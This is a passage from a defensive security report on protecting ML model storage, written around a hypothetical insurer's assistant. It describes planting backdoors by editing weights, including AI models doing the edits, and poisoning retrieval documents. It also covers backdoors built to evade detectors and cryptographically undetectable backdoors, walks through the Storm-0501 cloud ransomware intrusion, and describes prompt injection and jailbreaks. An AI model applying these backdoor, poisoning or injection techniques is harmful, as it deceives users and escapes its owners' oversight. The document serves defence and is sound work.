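An intruder who can write to the model bucket can change the weights directly, without going through the training process. The simplest way is to replace the whole file, as Hawkins did in his SageMaker test. If the insurer adapted a public model, an intruder can download the same model, train a backdoor into it elsewhere and upload the result.

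An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing a small part of a model's existing weights. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), BadEdit was the first method to treat planting a backdoor as this kind of edit. It worked on models as large as Llama-2-13B, and the backdoors survived later fine-tuning, but human experts had to work out which weights to change and how.

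AI models can now do some of the work of inserting a backdoor into another model's weights. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, gave five AI models the weights of small target models and a plain-language description of the backdoor to insert. The AI models could read and change the weights, but they couldn't run the target model or see examples of its task.

One target was a language model with about 494 million parameters that sorted news articles into four categories. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 of these parameters (0.02%) to insert a backdoor meant to make the model label any article ending with a certain trigger word as sports. The edited model labelled all 1,710 test articles containing the trigger as sports. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, or about 22 more mistakes in 7,600 articles.

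The other four AI models failed on this target, although all five succeeded on a much simpler model that recognises handwritten digits. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of the attempts, so the results show that such an edit is possible but not how often it would work.

DeepSeek Flash, one of the four that failed, did much better in another experiment that month. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, asked it to edit three models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters so that they would classify a positive review as negative whenever a certain symbol followed it. Across 18 runs, the backdoor worked 99.2% of the time on average, and the models' scores on general tests stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A run took about 17 minutes and cost $1.74.

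This time, DeepSeek Flash had several hundred example reviews and could run the target model to test each edit. These advantages probably explain much of the improvement, though the tasks were also different. An intruder who has downloaded the weights could test edits the same way on a private computer, then upload a version that works.

Both experiments used small models and simple classification tasks. Wang and colleagues also mention Lazarus, a Microsoft Research project that edited a few of a model's neurons to make AI agents take malicious actions. Lazarus used a specialised method instead of leaving the whole edit to a general-purpose AI model.

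An attacker can edit a model's weights without changing the file's name, format or size. The safetensors format doesn't prevent this, because the edited file still contains only numbers. The serving machines start using the altered model the next time they load the weights.

### Changing the documents a model consults

An intruder can also change the assistant's answers by editing the policy documents it looks up. The change takes effect as soon as the system indexes the new version. For this to work, the false document has to match the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it, and the model then has to base its answer on it.

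PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, was the first systematic demonstration of this attack on language models. *TRIS* (2026), a paper about defences, reports that the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time with five false documents per question. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) notes that in a later test, the success rate fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand.

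In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used only one false document per question. Each document acknowledged the correct answer, described invented events that supposedly overturned it, and listed authorities that now accepted a false answer. For example, a document might say that older cast lists named Greg Wise as Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but that newly found studio contracts showed that Hugh Grant played the role.

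The researchers tested four models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 questions from each of three public collections. The models gave the false answer for 61% to 91% of the questions, depending on the collection and model.

The attack may succeed less often than this on large document stores. In the collection where it worked best, the 100 false documents were mixed with only 115 to 127 genuine ones. In the largest collection, with 9,139 genuine documents, the success rate was 61% to 63%, though its questions were also different. An insurer with a few hundred policy documents would be closer to the smallest collection.

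The attackers in this experiment could only add documents. An intruder with write access to storage can also overwrite genuine ones. *DenialRAG* (2026) includes this possibility in its description of the threat and lists company wikis and shared documentation as possible targets. Suppose only one document gives the insurer's deadline for claims, and an intruder changes the deadline from 30 days to 90. No other document contradicts the false deadline, so policyholders who trust the assistant may claim too late.

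An altered document is easier to repair than a backdoor in a model's weights. Staff can read the document, and restoring the original corrects the assistant's answers once the system has indexed the restored version.

### Deletion and ransom in real attacks

All the experiments so far in this section used the researchers' own test systems, and none involved breaking into a company's storage. Microsoft lists poisoning as something intruders may do with stored training data, but it doesn't describe a case. However, a victim might never notice a few altered examples or parameters, just as they might never notice that weights had been stolen.

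By contrast, victims notice deletion and ransom, and the attacker usually contacts them. Microsoft describes how Storm-0501, a criminal group, attacked a large company with several subsidiaries. The group already controlled part of the company's internal network and looked for a way into Azure from there, rather than starting with a leaked storage key.

Multi-factor authentication blocked the group's first attempts to sign in as privileged users. The group then found a non-human account that had the highest administrator role and no second factor set up. It reset the account's password and registered its own second factor. After several failed attempts from other devices, it found a company server from which Azure would accept the login.

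The group gave itself the Owner role on all the company's Azure subscriptions. It opened storage accounts to the internet, fetched the account keys where key access was still on, and copied the data out. It then deleted storage accounts, snapshots and backups in bulk. Locks and write-once settings stopped some deletions, so the group removed several of these protections and continued deleting.

Some files were still protected, which the group encrypted with a new key before deleting the key. Azure keeps deleted keys of this kind for 90 days by default, so the company could still recover the files. The group demanded a ransom through a Microsoft Teams account it had taken over.

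Datadog Security Labs' *Holding blobs for ransom* (2026) points out that the encryption feature the group used applies only to newly written files, so the group must have copied or re-uploaded the existing ones, a step that Microsoft doesn't explain.

Other attacks needed far fewer permissions. In 2023, the BlackCat ransomware gang downloaded files from victims' Azure storage, encrypted them and overwrote the originals with the encrypted versions. Datadog says a stolen account key would have been enough for this, but doesn't say how the gang got in. The link in the earlier example would also have been enough, because it allowed reading and writing.

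An attack on Amazon S3 reported in January 2025 used a different method. A group known as Codefinger abused a feature that lets customers encrypt files with a key they supply. In November 2025, AWS announced that it would phase out the feature, partly because of security concerns. Azure still offers a similar feature, and its logs don't distinguish uploads that use it from normal uploads. Datadog knows of no public reports of attackers using the Azure version.

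Neither Microsoft nor Datadog mentions models or training data among the files these groups attacked, but the same methods work on any file in storage.

### What a team loses

Suppose an intruder deletes the insurer's files and the insurer has no backup. The consequences depend on which files are gone:

| Deleted files | First effect | How to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Raw letters and transcripts | None on the running assistant | Impossible if these were the only copies |
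| Cleaned dataset | The next training run fails | Clean the raw files and write the answers again |
| Checkpoints | An interrupted training run has to start again | Pay for the computing time again |
| Final weights | Serving machines fail when they next try to load the model | Export them from a checkpoint or train again |
| Retrieval documents | The assistant loses access to the policy wording | Collect them again from the departments that wrote them |

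Losing the checkpoints for a small adapted model may waste only a few hours of training, but a longer run is more expensive. Two weeks on four graphics servers would cost about $44,000 at $32.77 an hour each, the price of the server in the Sysdig case. If the intruder deletes the checkpoints near the end and the machines then restart, the insurer loses nearly all of that work. With a recent copy elsewhere, it would lose only the progress since that copy.

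Checkpoints can also contain information that the final weights don't, such as the training program's record of its recent adjustments. Souly and colleagues used saved records of this kind to resume training a public model, Pythia, from its halfway point. A team that finds poison in its data could similarly resume from a checkpoint saved before the poison arrived, using clean data. Without such a checkpoint, it would have to restart training from the beginning.

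## When storage security matters more than defences in the model

An intruder who replaces the insurer's weights bypasses any defences the old weights had learned. Developers put a lot of work into model-level defences, which protect a model through its own behaviour or through software around it. Adversarial training shows the model manipulated inputs so that it learns to handle them. Refusal training teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, and input filters block suspicious messages before they reach it. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that safety often depends on security, because attackers can target the safety mechanisms themselves.

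For a model in cloud storage, the case for securing the storage first rests on four claims:

- A model-level defence belongs to particular weights and code, and anyone who can write to the storage can replace both.
- Anyone who can read the storage gains full knowledge of the model.
- Attackers take the cheapest route to what they want.
- A weak credential is often the cheapest route.

If all four claims are true of a company, it gains little by improving its model's defences while an old account key still works, but the claims are not equally strong.

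### A test result applies to one file

Suppose the insurer tests its assistant in March, confirms that it won't reveal other customers' details, and puts it into service. If an intruder replaces the weights in April, the March results don't apply to the model customers are now using.

An intruder who replaces a model's weights also removes the effects of refusal training and adversarial training. An input filter often runs as a separate program, so it keeps working unless the intruder can change its code too. But a filter that checks for suspicious messages would let through an ordinary question about the deadline for claims, and the new model could give the wrong date.

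This claim holds only for credentials that let the holder write to a file the machines load. Azure's account key allows this, but a read-only link to the weights and the serving identity in the insurer's layout do not.

Repeating the March tests would catch a crude swap, such as a replacement model that no longer refuses harmful requests, but would probably miss a backdoor. When GPT-6 Astra edited a small news classifier for Wang and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary articles fell by only 0.29 percentage points.

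Finding a backdoor's trigger by trial and error is impractical even when the trigger is short. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions such as the capital of Peru. In one design, putting "Quartz ledger:" before the question made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. That phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 5.8 × 10^18 possible phrases of the same length. A tester who tried a thousand a second would need 185 million years to try them all.

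Many triggers are easier to hit than this suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token from it is enough. Trying every token in that vocabulary would take 49 seconds. But the tester still has to recognise the misbehaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish and hard if it gets one deadline wrong.

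### Looking for backdoors

Microsoft's scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It feeds the model the markers that normally open a chat, collects the output, and picks out suspicious phrases. It then checks whether a phrase draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger.

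Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Khilar reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

A trigger can also be a topic or a tone instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive writing about Harry Potter. The scanner works only if the model leaks its trigger, so the researchers sampled 512 texts from the model to see whether it would. Only one was related to the backdoor. They tested this step alone, so the experiment doesn't show how the complete scanner would have performed.

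Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the public model it was adapted from, and identifies the tokens that the changes affect unusually strongly. It does this without running the suspect model. As a baseline, it needs about five clean models adapted from the same original. The insurer could supply these, since it started from a public model.

The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tried to evade it by training eight backdoored models with a penalty for the pattern it looks for. The method failed on all eight, while the backdoors still worked every time and the models answered normal questions as well as before. The models were also small, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

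Another approach is to watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports perfect detection on a language model designed to evade such monitoring. But an intruder who can change the code on the serving machines can switch the monitor off.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Researchers have proved that no test can detect certain backdoors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. A customer who has bribed the company changes the last few digits of the requested amount so that the application carries a valid signature, and the model approves the loan. The bank would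 have to forge a signature to find such an application by testing.

This method works on any finished classifier and doesn't require its training data, so an intruder with write access could in principle use it on a stored model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a backdoor can survive further training. Their proof that it can't be detected covers only a tester who sends inputs and looks at the answers. Someone with the file can examine the weights and might notice the added check.

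For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result that even a detector with all the weights and training data can't find the backdoor in a reasonable time, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Both types use a single layer of randomly chosen features, which makes them far simpler than a chatbot. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out a weakness in one of the two constructions: someone without the secret key can produce stronger manipulated inputs than the person who has it.

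Bogdanov and colleagues' construction works in networks with many layers, and even a detector with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The construction requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and it limits how much the later layers can stretch or shrink the differences between inputs. The backdoor is also narrower than a trigger phrase. It lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, which could help someone get past a recognition system. An earlier construction by other researchers covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

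Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors planted through training data are easier to recover. If a training program can learn the trigger rule from an attacker's labelled examples, a defender can run the same program on as many labelled examples and learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The trigger was a property of a list of 16 numbers. When it depended on one secret position in the list, the attacker's models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When it depended on all 16 positions in a way that is very hard to learn, neither side did better than guessing.

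This result assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which the owner of a swapped model usually lacks. Kaneko also excludes backdoors written directly into the weights, which an attacker with write access to a model bucket can create.

Tests and detectors are therefore a poor substitute for protecting the insurer's file. The insurer can detect a swap by comparing the stored file with a trusted copy of the one it tested. This doesn't require finding the backdoor, so it works however well the intruder has hidden it. Detectors are more useful when no clean copy exists, as with a model from a stranger or a dataset that someone poisoned before training.

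### What an attacker gains from the weights

An attacker who steals a model's weights can compute gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the model's output. Researchers use gradients to build inputs that defeat a model's defences.

Attackers often don't need gradient-based techniques. Microsoft has a red team that attacks the company's own AI products to find weaknesses, and by October 2024 it had tested more than 100 of them. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that basic techniques often worked as well, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused to produce illegal content when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the same instructions in a picture.

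This observation predates chatbots. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that seemed to have fooled a phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real attacker had used gradients to get past an intrusion detector. It adds that real attackers don't have access to a deployed model's gradients. The lack of such attacks may therefore be partly due to the weights being secret, and a leaked storage key would expose them.

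Some model-level defences don't depend on secrecy. Certified robustness, for example, guarantees that no change to a given input below a certain size can alter the model's answer, whatever the attacker knows about the model. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn users not to overinterpret this guarantee. An already manipulated input can also receive a certificate, and the usual certificates don't protect against backdoors or theft. Each certificate also applies to only one set of weights, so it no longer holds if an intruder replaces the file.

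Full knowledge of a model helps an attacker but is seldom necessary. The stronger reason to block read access is that an intruder who has it can copy the model and the data, and refusal training cannot prevent someone from downloading files from a storage bucket.

### How attackers get into cloud accounts

Google publishes figures on how intruders first get into its customers' cloud environments. The latest are in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026):

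| Way in | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21% |
| Exposed interfaces | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Flaws in customers' software | 2.9% | 44.5% |

Google Cloud reports that attackers got in through software flaws more often than through weak credentials, for the first time since its reports began in 2021. Google thinks its stricter defaults and better protection of credentials may have pushed attackers towards unpatched software. If so, the figures support the claim that attackers take the easiest route, and show that this isn't always a weak credential.

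Weak credentials and misconfiguration together still made up 48.2% of cases in the second half of the year, slightly more than software flaws. The figures cover only part of the activity Google observed, and only on its own cloud. An attacker who exploits a software flaw can also reach the storage if the flawed program runs on a machine whose identity has access to the buckets.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives very different numbers in the same report. In its investigations of major cloud and online-software environments during the same six months, intruders got in through identity problems in 83% of cases and through software flaws in 2%. Mandiant's clients have probably suffered more serious breaches than the typical victim in Google's other data, which includes automated attacks that install cryptocurrency miners.

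Most "identity problems" have little to do with storage keys. Mandiant attributed 21% of its cases to stolen credentials, another 21% to trusted outside companies that intruders had compromised, and 17% to someone tricking staff over the phone. One of the stolen-credential cases resembles that of the key in the data scientist's notebook. An intruder got into a company in late 2025 with Amazon access keys that had probably leaked in 2022.

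Unit 42's figures have the same problem. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) covers Unit 42's review of more than 750 incidents, 65% of which began with an identity-based technique. Previously leaked credentials accounted for 13% and password guessing for 8%. Phishing and software flaws each accounted for 22%.

Darktrace, which sells security software, saw attackers shifting from exploiting software flaws to targeting identities, including those of programs, in the first half of 2026. This is the opposite of the trend Google saw, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (2026) gives no percentages to compare with Google's.

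None of these figures covers machine-learning storage separately. MITRE's ATLAS focuses on AI systems. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) praises it for linking each technique to documented examples, but these can't show how common each technique is. The Clearview case in ATLAS involved storage keys, unlike the Proofpoint case.

The Sysdig intrusion, which began with a key in a public bucket, shows that real attackers look for AI storage. On this evidence, weak credentials are a common way into a cloud account, but no longer consistently the most common.

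### Attacks that need no storage access

Many attacks on AI systems would work just as well if the storage were perfectly secure. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that helps a company's security staff decide which alerts are urgent. An attacker hides instructions in material that the assistant will later look up. The assistant follows them, marks a serious alert as minor and doesn't pass it on to a human.

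Prompt injection can work without the attacker stealing a credential or changing a file in the company's storage, so a test that looks only for those things could miss it. Language models receive their owner's instructions and outside material as one stream of text and often fail to keep the two apart.

Jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals, need even less access, since anyone who can talk to the assistant can try one. Distillation doesn't need storage access either, because it uses only the model's answers.

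Prompt injection does more damage when the model can take actions. In one of Microsoft's tests, the red team used injected prompts in a less common language to learn which internal functions a product had. The team then planted instructions that made the product write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote these prompts by hand.

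Published weights further weaken the argument for storage security because they aren't secret. But an intruder with write access to the insurer's storage can still replace its copy of the model, which answers policyholders. The insurer's transcripts and keys also aren't part of the public release.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to examine a model's behaviour as well as its infrastructure, but they expect that breaking into the infrastructure will remain the most important route of attack in many systems. They give no incident counts to support this judgement.

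The two kinds of attack can also combine. Suppose the insurer lets an AI agent tidy up its data bucket. A stranger who gets instructions into a file the agent reads could make it delete or overwrite other files, without needing a credential. Although the weakness is in the model, the agent's storage permissions determine how much damage the attack can do.

### An example with numbers

A company that has to choose between the two can start with rough estimates of its own risks. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of a serious incident through its storage at 6% a year, and through the model's behaviour at 3%. These numbers are invented, and few companies could estimate their real ones with much confidence. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident in a year is:

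total risk = 1 − (1 − storage risk) × (1 − model risk)

For the insurer, that is 1 − 0.94 × 0.97, or 8.8%. The table shows what different improvements would achieve for the insurer, and for a company that has already secured its storage well but whose agent reads strangers' emails and can make payments.

| Situation | Storage risk | Model risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's assistant today | 6% | 3% | 8.8% |
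| Model risk halved | 6% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| Storage risk halved | 3% | 3% | 5.9% |
| Storage risk cut to 1% | 1% | 3% | 4.0% |
| Payment agent today | 1% | 30% | 30.7% |
| Model risk halved | 1% | 15% | 15.9% |
| Storage risk removed | 0% | 30% | 30.0% |

The insurer should start with its storage. Even if its model never misbehaved, it would still face a 6% risk. Its risk would be lower than that if it cut the storage risk to 1% and left the model alone. Replacing a few old keys could plausibly achieve this, because much of the storage risk may come from a handful of credentials.

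For the payment agent, by contrast, defences in the model matter more than storage security. Perfectly secure storage would lower the total risk by less than one percentage point, while halving the model risk would nearly halve the total.

These percentages don't reflect how much damage each incident does. Suppose a typical successful attack on the payment agent costs $20,000, because the bank blocks larger transfers, while a storage breach would cost $2 million. The expected yearly loss is then $6,000 through the model (30% of $20,000) and $20,000 through the storage (1% of $2 million). Halving the storage risk would save $10,000 a year, while halving the model risk would save only $3,000, so securing the storage is again the priority. Without the limit on transfers, the priority could easily switch back to defending the model.

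The formula also assumes that neither risk affects the other. In practice, an intruder who copies the weights can use them to prepare attacks on the model, and an agent that follows a stranger's instructions can damage the storage. If a company's agent has broad storage rights, restricting them should therefore reduce both risks.

### Which to fix first

Securing storage should come before adding defences to the model when a long-lived credential can change the weights, training data or scripts, and copies of that credential may be in places the owner has lost track of. The case is stronger if the files are private and valuable, and if the model only answers questions from people the company knows. The insurer fits this description as long as its account keys remain valid and its assistant can't take actions for policyholders.

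The model's defences should come first when strangers can get text into its input, it can do something harmful in response, and its storage already accepts only short-lived credentials with narrow rights. The most effective defence may then be to limit what the model can do, since the company can't rely on it to recognise every malicious instruction.

The developer of a leading model may have no sensible way to rank storage security against defences in the model. The weights are very expensive to train, and very large numbers of strangers use the model every day, so a failure of either kind could be severe.

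The choice is simpler when the owner knows a key has leaked. If that key can overwrite the weights, the owner should replace it before working on defences against manipulated inputs, even at the company with the payment agent, because replacing a key is a job that can be finished. Work on those defences doesn't end. Cullen and colleagues describe a long cycle in which each new defence stopped particular attacks until somebody found one it didn't cover.

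## Controls on who can reach the storage

The insurer can replace a leaked account key within minutes, but the new key gives the same access and can leak in the same way. A more lasting fix is to change the insurer's programs so that none of them needs such a key. A team that turns off old credentials before then stops its own training runs.

Even simply replacing a key causes some disruption. Azure Machine Learning reaches storage through datastores, which are saved connections, and a datastore that uses a key fails when the key changes. According to Microsoft's *Regenerate storage account access keys*, one command updates the workspace, but the team also has to find every datastore that uses the account and register it again. Doing only one of these steps may cause errors. If a key has leaked, the team has to replace it despite the disruption. Otherwise, it can put the same effort into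 removing the key.

### Finding the storage and closing it to strangers

The insurer should start by listing all its storage accounts, including those that a platform created automatically. A single search in Azure can show every account and its key setting. The list should include accounts behind hubs in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. Microsoft also connects these hubs to storage with a shared key by default.

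The insurer also needs to know who can get each key. Azure Machine Learning stores the keys and links for its datastores in the workspace's key vault. Microsoft's *Authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other Azure services* notes that other workspace users with sufficient rights can retrieve them. The list will still be incomplete, because Azure keeps no record of links signed with an account key. This is a good time to turn on storage logs, which the insurer will need later to find the programs that use keys.

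The next step is to block anonymous access for each storage account. The block overrides the settings of individual containers, so nobody can make a container public by mistake. New accounts have the block by default, but Microsoft's *Configure storage account security settings* advises checking older ones. Microsoft's *Azure Policy built-in definitions for Azure Storage* includes a rule for enforcing the block across many accounts.

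The block breaks any public downloads the owner wants to offer, so those files should move to a separate storage account. It doesn't stop someone who uses a stolen key or signed link. It also doesn't cover the `$web` container, which Azure uses for simple websites and always leaves public. Microsoft warns that an intruder could turn on website hosting and copy private files into `$web`.

### Replacing stored keys with managed identities

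To replace a key, the insurer attaches a managed identity to the machine that runs the program, gives that identity a role on the storage, and deletes the key from the code. Azure Machine Learning's datastores can also use an identity instead of a key. They then hold only the location of the storage, so a colleague who opens the key vault finds no storage key.

A training job can run under the machine's identity or that of the person who started it, according to Microsoft. The machine's identity is the better choice for scheduled jobs, because a tampered script would otherwise have that person's rights. The workspace also has its own identity, but it is too powerful to share with training code because Microsoft gives it write access to the files in the storage account and access to every secret in the key vault. Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services*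 describes separate managed identities for training clusters and for the endpoints that serve models.

Managed identities exist only inside the provider's cloud. A script on a data scientist's laptop has to use that person's sign-in, and a program on the insurer's own servers needs another way to authenticate. An intruder who controls a cloud machine can still request tokens as that machine.

Teams may also hesitate because Azure checks the identity and its permissions on every request, which slows training runs that read a very large number of files. Microsoft's *Faster, Secure Reads for AI Workloads* (2026) describes a faster method, which the company released in preview in November 2026. The program signs in once and receives a temporary key for reading one container. For the next five minutes, it signs each read with that key, and Azure skips the full permission check.

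Azure ties the temporary key to the network connection of the program that requested it, which makes a stolen copy hard to use elsewhere. The log still records the identity behind each read. Because Azure checks permissions only at the start, an identity that has just lost its rights could presumably keep reading until the five minutes are up.

Chen (2025) announced in *Azure Storage APIs gain Entra ID and RBAC support* that several more storage operations, including one that retrieves information about the account, now accept Entra ID sign-ins, which leaves fewer reasons to keep a key.

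### Switching off Azure's account keys

The old keys still work after every program has stopped using them, so the insurer has to set Azure to reject them. Before doing that, it should check what still uses them. Azure's metrics count requests by authentication method, and its logs show which IP addresses and programs sent them. Microsoft provides a sample search that lists the ten busiest sources over the past seven days.

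Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* recommends measuring over a representative period, which for the insurer means at least one full cycle of its least frequent job. A week can miss a monthly retraining job, and a list of the ten busiest sources can omit a program that uses the key once a night.

Azure's metrics count all signed links in one category, although only some depend on an account key. The count may therefore never fall to zero, even when turning off account-key access would break nothing.

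While it measures, the insurer can apply an Azure policy in audit mode, which lists the storage accounts that accept keys but blocks nothing. It then moves the remaining programs to managed identities and turns off key access one account at a time. Any program still using a key for that account immediately gets an error. If the insurer has overlooked an important program, it can turn key access back on while it fixes it.

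The last step is to change the policy from audit to deny, which can take up to 30 minutes to take effect. Nobody covered by the policy can then create an account that accepts keys or turn keys back on in an existing one. Without the policy, anyone who can manage a storage account could turn its keys back on. But the policy doesn't switch off keys in accounts that already accept them, so the insurer still has to change those accounts itself or run a separate correction task.

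Turning off key access immediately stops account SAS and service SAS links from working, whatever their expiry date, because they were signed with an account key. User delegation SAS links, which aren't signed with an account key, continue to work. The setting doesn't change the keys, so a link valid until 2051 would presumably work again if somebody turned key access back on. Replacing both keys after turning off key access removes that risk.

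Turning off account keys also lets the insurer use Conditional Access, an Entra ID feature that sets rules for signing in, such as requiring a company device. Microsoft says these rules can protect a storage account only when its keys are turned off, since anyone with a key can skip the sign-in.

Turning off account keys does not block anonymous requests, which still succeed if the container is public. It may break access to Azure's file shares. The web portal opens them with an account key by default, and Cloud Shell, Azure's command line in the browser, saves its files in a file share. The insurer can give users suitable roles, move the file shares to another account, or leave keys on for the accounts that contain them. The last option suits a machine-learning workspace poorly, because the workspace keeps its notebooks in a file share and its storage account would therefore still accept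 keys.

### Azure Machine Learning without keys

The insurer has to switch the workspace to identity-based access before it turns off keys. It also needs to give its data scientists one role for ordinary files and another for file shares. Some functions need more roles. For example, jobs that split work across many machines use Azure's queues and tables, and Microsoft lists a separate role for each.

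Most of the platform then works without keys. As of December 2025, Microsoft listed two exceptions:

- Model packages, which bundle a model with the software it needs, had known problems and were unsupported.
- A data scientist's cloud machine couldn't use an identity that Azure creates along with the machine. It needed one that the customer had created separately.

Notebooks may be a third exception. Microsoft's documentation says they work in the web interface if the user has the role for file shares. But in January 2026, a user on Microsoft Q&A (*Can't access AML Notebooks*) could no longer open any notebooks, despite assigning what looked like the right roles. A Microsoft moderator got the same error after turning off keys and suggested using Jupyter or VS Code to open them. One forum answer doesn't show how common the problem was or whether Microsoft has since fixed it, so the insurer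 should try the change on a test workspace first.

The role for file shares also leaves open the attack that NetSPI demonstrated, because it lets each data scientist write to the whole file share, including colleagues' notebooks. Turning off keys keeps out a stranger with a leaked key, but an attacker who hijacks a data scientist's account could still add code to a colleague's notebook.

### Signed links for outsiders

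The contractor who tests the insurer's model has no role on its storage, so they need a link to access it. With account keys disabled, the link must be a user delegation SAS (shared access signature), which lasts seven days at most. It can't create, delete or list containers, so a leaked link doesn't reveal what else the account holds.

However, many people can create such links. An ordinary role for reading files includes the right to sign links if the insurer assigns it for the whole storage account. An employee who can read the weights could then email a week-long link to anyone. Roles assigned for a single container don't include this right, so the insurer can assign roles that way and grant the right to sign links separately, only to people who share files with outsiders. An employee could still download the weights and send them another way.

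A link tied to one person is safer, since a stranger who finds it can't use it. ellievail explains that the recipient can belong to another organisation if the owner allows this in the storage account's settings. The contractor must also have an Entra ID account and send the insurer two identifiers, which is more work than clicking a link.

These links were still in preview in February 2026, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced their general release by early December. *Create a user delegation SAS for Azure Blob*, part of Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, recommends them without calling them a preview. The insurer could reasonably use them with a contractor now, but shouldn't build a critical system around them until Microsoft confirms the release.

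User delegation links used to work only for Azure's object storage. In January 2026, Microsoft extended them to file shares, queues and tables (ellievail, 2026, *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues*). A team that kept account keys only to share files by link no longer needs them.

### Separate identities for training, staging and serving

In the insurer's original layout, the training identity could overwrite the weights that every serving machine loaded. A staging step removes this risk. Training saves its result as a candidate, another machine tests it, and a separate program copies it to the location the serving machines load from.

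| Identity | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Datasets, pipeline scripts, checkpoints | Checkpoints, candidate weights |
| Testing | Candidate weights, test questions | Test results |
| Staging | Candidate weights, test results | Approved weights |
| Serving | Approved weights, retrieval documents | User logs |
| Code release | Reviewed code | Pipeline scripts |

Testing and staging have separate identities because loading a pickle file can run code. If the testing machine could also approve models, code in a malicious model could approve that model. The code may still be able to fake good test results, so the insurer shouldn't rely on those alone.

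Data scientists can read the cleaned datasets and edit notebooks, but their code reaches the pipeline only after a colleague has reviewed it. Administrators manage the storage accounts but have no role that lets them read files. An Owner could assign themselves that role, but this leaves a record, and they can't avoid the record by using an account key because key access is disabled.

On Azure, each type of file needs its own container. Azure's standard role for writing files also allows deleting them, so the insurer has to define a custom role without delete permission.

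The serving row is harder to achieve on Azure Machine Learning. The platform automatically gives the endpoints it manages the standard role for writing files, and Microsoft tells customers not to change this. The insurer could keep its approved weights in a separate storage account, where the automatic role doesn't apply, and give the endpoint a second identity that can only read them.

### Bucket names and network limits

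Separate identities don't help if a program sends the model to somebody else's bucket, as in the attacks on Google's and Amazon's default bucket names. The insurer should create its buckets in advance and enter their names in its settings instead of letting the software choose. Amazon also lets a program include the expected owner's account number in each request, and refuses the request if the bucket belongs to someone else. This check takes almost no effort to add, but every program needs an update if the bucket moves to another account.

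With network limits, the insurer can set its storage accounts to accept requests only from its own cloud network, so a leaked key or token doesn't work outside that network. The limits don't stop an intruder who has taken over a machine inside it. An intruder with management rights can also loosen them, as the Storm-0501 group did when it opened storage accounts to the internet.

Network limits can also cause problems for legitimate users. An outside contractor's requests come from a network that isn't allowed, and Azure Machine Learning's web interface needs extra setup. Microsoft's requirements include a private endpoint, which connects the workspace to the insurer's network without using the public internet. The limits are therefore easier to add once the insurer knows which programs and people use the storage.

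### Scanning for secrets and keeping logs

Amazon access keys, database passwords and other secrets can still leak even if the insurer turns off Azure's account keys. A secret scanner searches files for text that looks like a credential. It works best before a developer publishes the code, because people may copy a key within minutes of it becoming public. The insurer should also scan notebooks, job logs, container images and datasets, since researchers have found working keys in all of them.

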